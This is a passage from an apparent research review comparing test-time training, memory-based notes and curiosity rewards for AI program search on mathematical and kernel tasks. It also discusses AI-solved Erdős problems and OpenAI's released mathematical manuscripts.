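The researchers also tested what happens without each part of the method. These are the fastest TriMul programs from four versions, in microseconds:

| | Each attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions greatly reduced the program's running time, even with frozen weights. Training the weights hardly helped when each attempt started from scratch, but it cut the running time by 42% when attempts could build on earlier ones. Only training combined with building on earlier attempts beat the best human program. The objective also mattered, since training to maximize average reward reached only 1,986 microseconds, close to the frozen model's result.

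The comparison covers only one task, with one result per version, and the researchers say more tuning might have improved the weaker versions. The comparison still suggests that much of the benefit comes from the stored solutions and that training helps the model use them better.

### Notes instead of weight updates

If stored solutions matter this much, better notes might replace training altogether. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tries this with Test-Time Memory Evolution (TTME), which keeps the model's weights fixed and has the model write lessons into an external memory.

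One part of the memory holds practical advice, such as how to avoid a common error, and the other holds ideas that have improved a program's score. Every few steps, the model reviews recent attempts and updates both parts. Before the next attempts, it picks ideas that might suit each program and turns them into specific instructions. The model follows these instructions in half of the new attempts and receives only the practical advice in the other half.

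Liu and colleagues put TTME into two existing search systems, TTT-Discover and the similar ThetaEvolve, in place of weight training:

| System and model | Task | Weight training | Frozen, no notes | TTME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | Erdős ↓ | 0.380932 | 0.380957 | 0.380927 |
| | First autocorrelation ↓ | 1.50525 | 1.505242 | 1.504329 |
| | Second autocorrelation ↑ | 0.9472 | 0.944771 | 0.949248 |
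| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Erdős ↓ | 0.380876 | 0.380945 | 0.380862 |
| | First autocorrelation ↓ | 1.50287 | 1.505966 | 1.502745 |
| | Second autocorrelation ↑ | 0.9591 | 0.953682 | 0.960784 |
| ThetaEvolve, distilled Qwen3-8B | Second autocorrelation ↑ | 0.9469 | 0.947375 | 0.948148 |
| | Third autocorrelation ↓ | 1.4930 | 1.519277 | 1.464224 |
| | Largest determinant ↑ | 0.5764 | 0.571085 | 0.579938 |

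TTME beat weight training in all nine settings. In the three settings with TTT-Discover and Qwen3-8B, it also used 82.8–84.6% less computation, counting the computation used to write notes. With gpt-oss-120b, it improved on TTT-Discover's records for the Erdős problem and the first autocorrelation inequality. On the second autocorrelation inequality, its best score was just below AlphaEvolve's 0.9610.

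However, Liu and colleagues copied the weight-training scores from the original papers instead of rerunning those systems, and they used one random seed under ThetaEvolve. Frozen search without notes matched weight training on one task and beat it on another, so weight training is sometimes an easy baseline to beat. All five tasks are mathematical constructions that a program can score precisely, and the results may not carry over to problems where most attempts get no useful score.

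Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran TTT-Discover three times on the Erdős problem with Qwen3-8B and got an average of 0.380995. The gap between this average and the published score of 0.380932 is more than ten times as large as TTME's advantage over the published score. TTME's leads on the first two autocorrelation problems are more convincing because they exceed the corresponding gaps between the two papers' TTT-Discover scores.

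Liu and colleagues also tested whether the notes matter. With gpt-oss-120b, removing either part of the memory eliminated most or all of the gain on the first autocorrelation inequality, but on the Erdős problem either part alone was almost as good as both. Combining the notes with weight training gave worse results than the notes alone on both tasks they tried. These results are evidence that a model with fixed weights can benefit from written experience. But TTME makes extra model calls to write and apply the notes, and frozen search without notes didn't get extra attempts to compensate.

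### Keeping the search varied

Training that favours the highest scores could make the model abandon an approach that starts badly but would eventually do better. CURIO, from October 2026, adds a reward for curiosity to TTT-Discover's kind of training. A small network learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change with each token it writes. When the model picks a token other than its most likely one, the advantage becomes

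$$\tilde A_t = A_t + \eta\, b_t$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage from the task's score, $b_t$ is the prediction error relative to the average, and $\eta$ shrinks during training. The model thus gets extra credit for departures that the small network finds hard to predict.

Feng and colleagues measured how varied the programs were at each stage:

| Training steps | Erdős, task reward only | Erdős, CURIO | Circle packing, task reward only | Circle packing, CURIO |
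|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 290 | 329 | 294 | 326 |
| 13–25 | 323 | 402 | 225 | 280 |
| 26–38 | 206 | 285 | 158 | 219 |
| 39–49 | 331 | 411 | 250 | 304 |

CURIO's programs were more varied at every stage, but the evidence that ordinary training destroys variety is mixed. In circle packing, where the goal is to fit circles with the largest total radius into a square, variety fell by almost half and then partly recovered. On the Erdős problem, it ended higher than it began. The measure compares only surface features of the code, such as its length and characters, so two versions of the same idea can look different. Feng and colleagues say the measure doesn't establish that the ideas were varied or what caused the better scores.

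Averaged over three runs, CURIO scored higher than training on task reward alone on five of six mathematical problems at every model size. The exception was circle packing, where both methods reached the best published score, so the extra variety brought no visible benefit. The largest gain was on the determinant problem with a 235-billion-parameter model, where the score rose from 0.7846 to 0.9284. CURIO's average scores on the Erdős problem and the first two autocorrelation inequalities would not have set records.

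### Training only the planner

In TTT-Discover, a good idea can get a low reward because the model made a mistake in the code. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), also from October, addresses this by dividing the work between two models. Its method, Guidance-TTT, trains the small Qwen3-8B to suggest changes in words, while the much stronger GLM-5.2 writes the code with its weights frozen.

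They tested versions of this arrangement on TriMul and on polyomino packing, which means fitting irregular tiles together with as little empty space as possible:

| Version | Polyomino score ↑ | TriMul, microseconds ↓ |
|---|---|---|
| Planner trained | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Planner frozen | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Planner trained, second earlier solution in its prompt | 82.12 | 1,167 |
| Qwen3-8B trained to plan and write the code | 41.63 | 9,665 |

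Training the planner raised the polyomino score by seven points, past the best human score of 89.10 and an earlier AI system's 89.40. This is a record, but it again came from known techniques. The much larger drop in the last row doesn't show that planning is the best thing to train, because that version also removed GLM-5.2. A fairer test would be to train GLM-5.2 on the whole task, or to use it, still frozen, as the planner too.

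Adding a second earlier solution to the planner's prompt worsened the result on polyominoes and improved it on TriMul, and both changes were larger than those from freezing the planner. The content of the planner's prompt can therefore matter as much as whether its weights are updated. Each version has only one reported score per task, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

When gpt-oss-120b wrote the code, Guidance-TTT scored 83.19 on polyominoes for about $120. TTT-Discover, which trained the same model directly, scored 83.72 for about $283. But Guidance-TTT cost more per attempt, since it made 3,840 attempts and TTT-Discover made 25,600.

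### Proving open conjectures

A proof of a conjecture either works or doesn't, unlike a step function, which can improve a bound by a tiny amount. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests AI systems on 68 of Paul Erdős's problems, all open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 unsolved ones for their difficulty and interest. The system has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step.

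Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, brought the total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
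| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These are records, and Astra can't have recalled the proofs because nobody had published any. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so those solutions weren't lucky hits among many attempts. But a single attempt can last many hours and include many failed ideas, so each may have involved a lot of trial and error. On the remaining problems, 172 attempts produced no solutions. Including the failures, the five solutions cost over $220,000.

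Writing a proof in Lean can be far harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model that fails on this benchmark may therefore still have had the right mathematical idea.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from one OpenAI release that month.

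### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

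Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. The share withdrawn, about 0.4%, isn't an estimate of the error rate, because one day is far too short to find most errors in hundreds of research papers.

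Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledges that those without a formal check may contain errors. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted hasn't endorsed the findings. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained about ten earlier OpenAI results.

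If the problems were open, the results that hold up are records, but that doesn't show where the ideas came from. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting earlier results, from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In another case, Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem. Related techniques soon solved other important problems. That work is valuable and original, but a known branch of mathematics is not a new concept in the sense that matters for Byrnes's claim.

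### What did the work?

A new record doesn't by itself show whether the model got lucky over many attempts, applied something it had learned in training, or used its attention circuits to learn from earlier attempts. Luck can be enough at this scale, since by the pass@k formula, a solution with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 25,600 attempts.

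A search can also improve steadily while the model learns nothing. Suppose one edit in 100 makes a program 1% faster, and the system always keeps the fastest version. After 25,600 edits, one after another, it would have about 256 improvements, and

$$1.01^{256} \approx 12.8$$

The program would be nearly 13 times as fast, even if the last edit was based on no better information than the first. The large benefit of stored solutions on TriMul could come partly from this kind of selection.

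To separate learning from selection, researchers could adapt the history test suggested earlier for language agents. They would give a frozen model the same starting program with real notes, notes from another problem, or no notes. Each condition would get the same total computation, including what is used to write notes, so the condition without notes would get more attempts. If real notes make each edit more likely to succeed and lead to a better final program, the model is using its experience.

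Researchers need a different control to test whether the model already knew the winning method. Before the search, they could ask the model to list every method it would consider. If the winning method is on the list, the model only had to work out during the search which known method to use and how. The model might also know methods it didn't list, so researchers could establish that the winning method was new to the model only by controlling its training data.

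None of these studies looked for circuits inside the models. Ablating induction heads, the obvious experiment, could easily mislead here because an edited program repeats most of the original, so removing the heads that copy text might ruin the code whether or not those heads help the model learn. A better experiment would block particular heads from reading the notes and scores but still let them read the program. If the edits then became no better than edits made without notes, while the model wrote code as well as before, those heads would be part of how it learns from experience.

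Outsiders can't inspect the internals of OpenAI's unreleased model, but OpenAI could use the same total computation to compare one long attempt with many short ones that each start without history. If the long attempts solved more problems, that would suggest that keeping the history helps, although a long proof may just need more time than a short attempt allows. OpenAI has published summaries of some of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computation used, but not the prompts, so others can't tell how much guidance the model had at the start.
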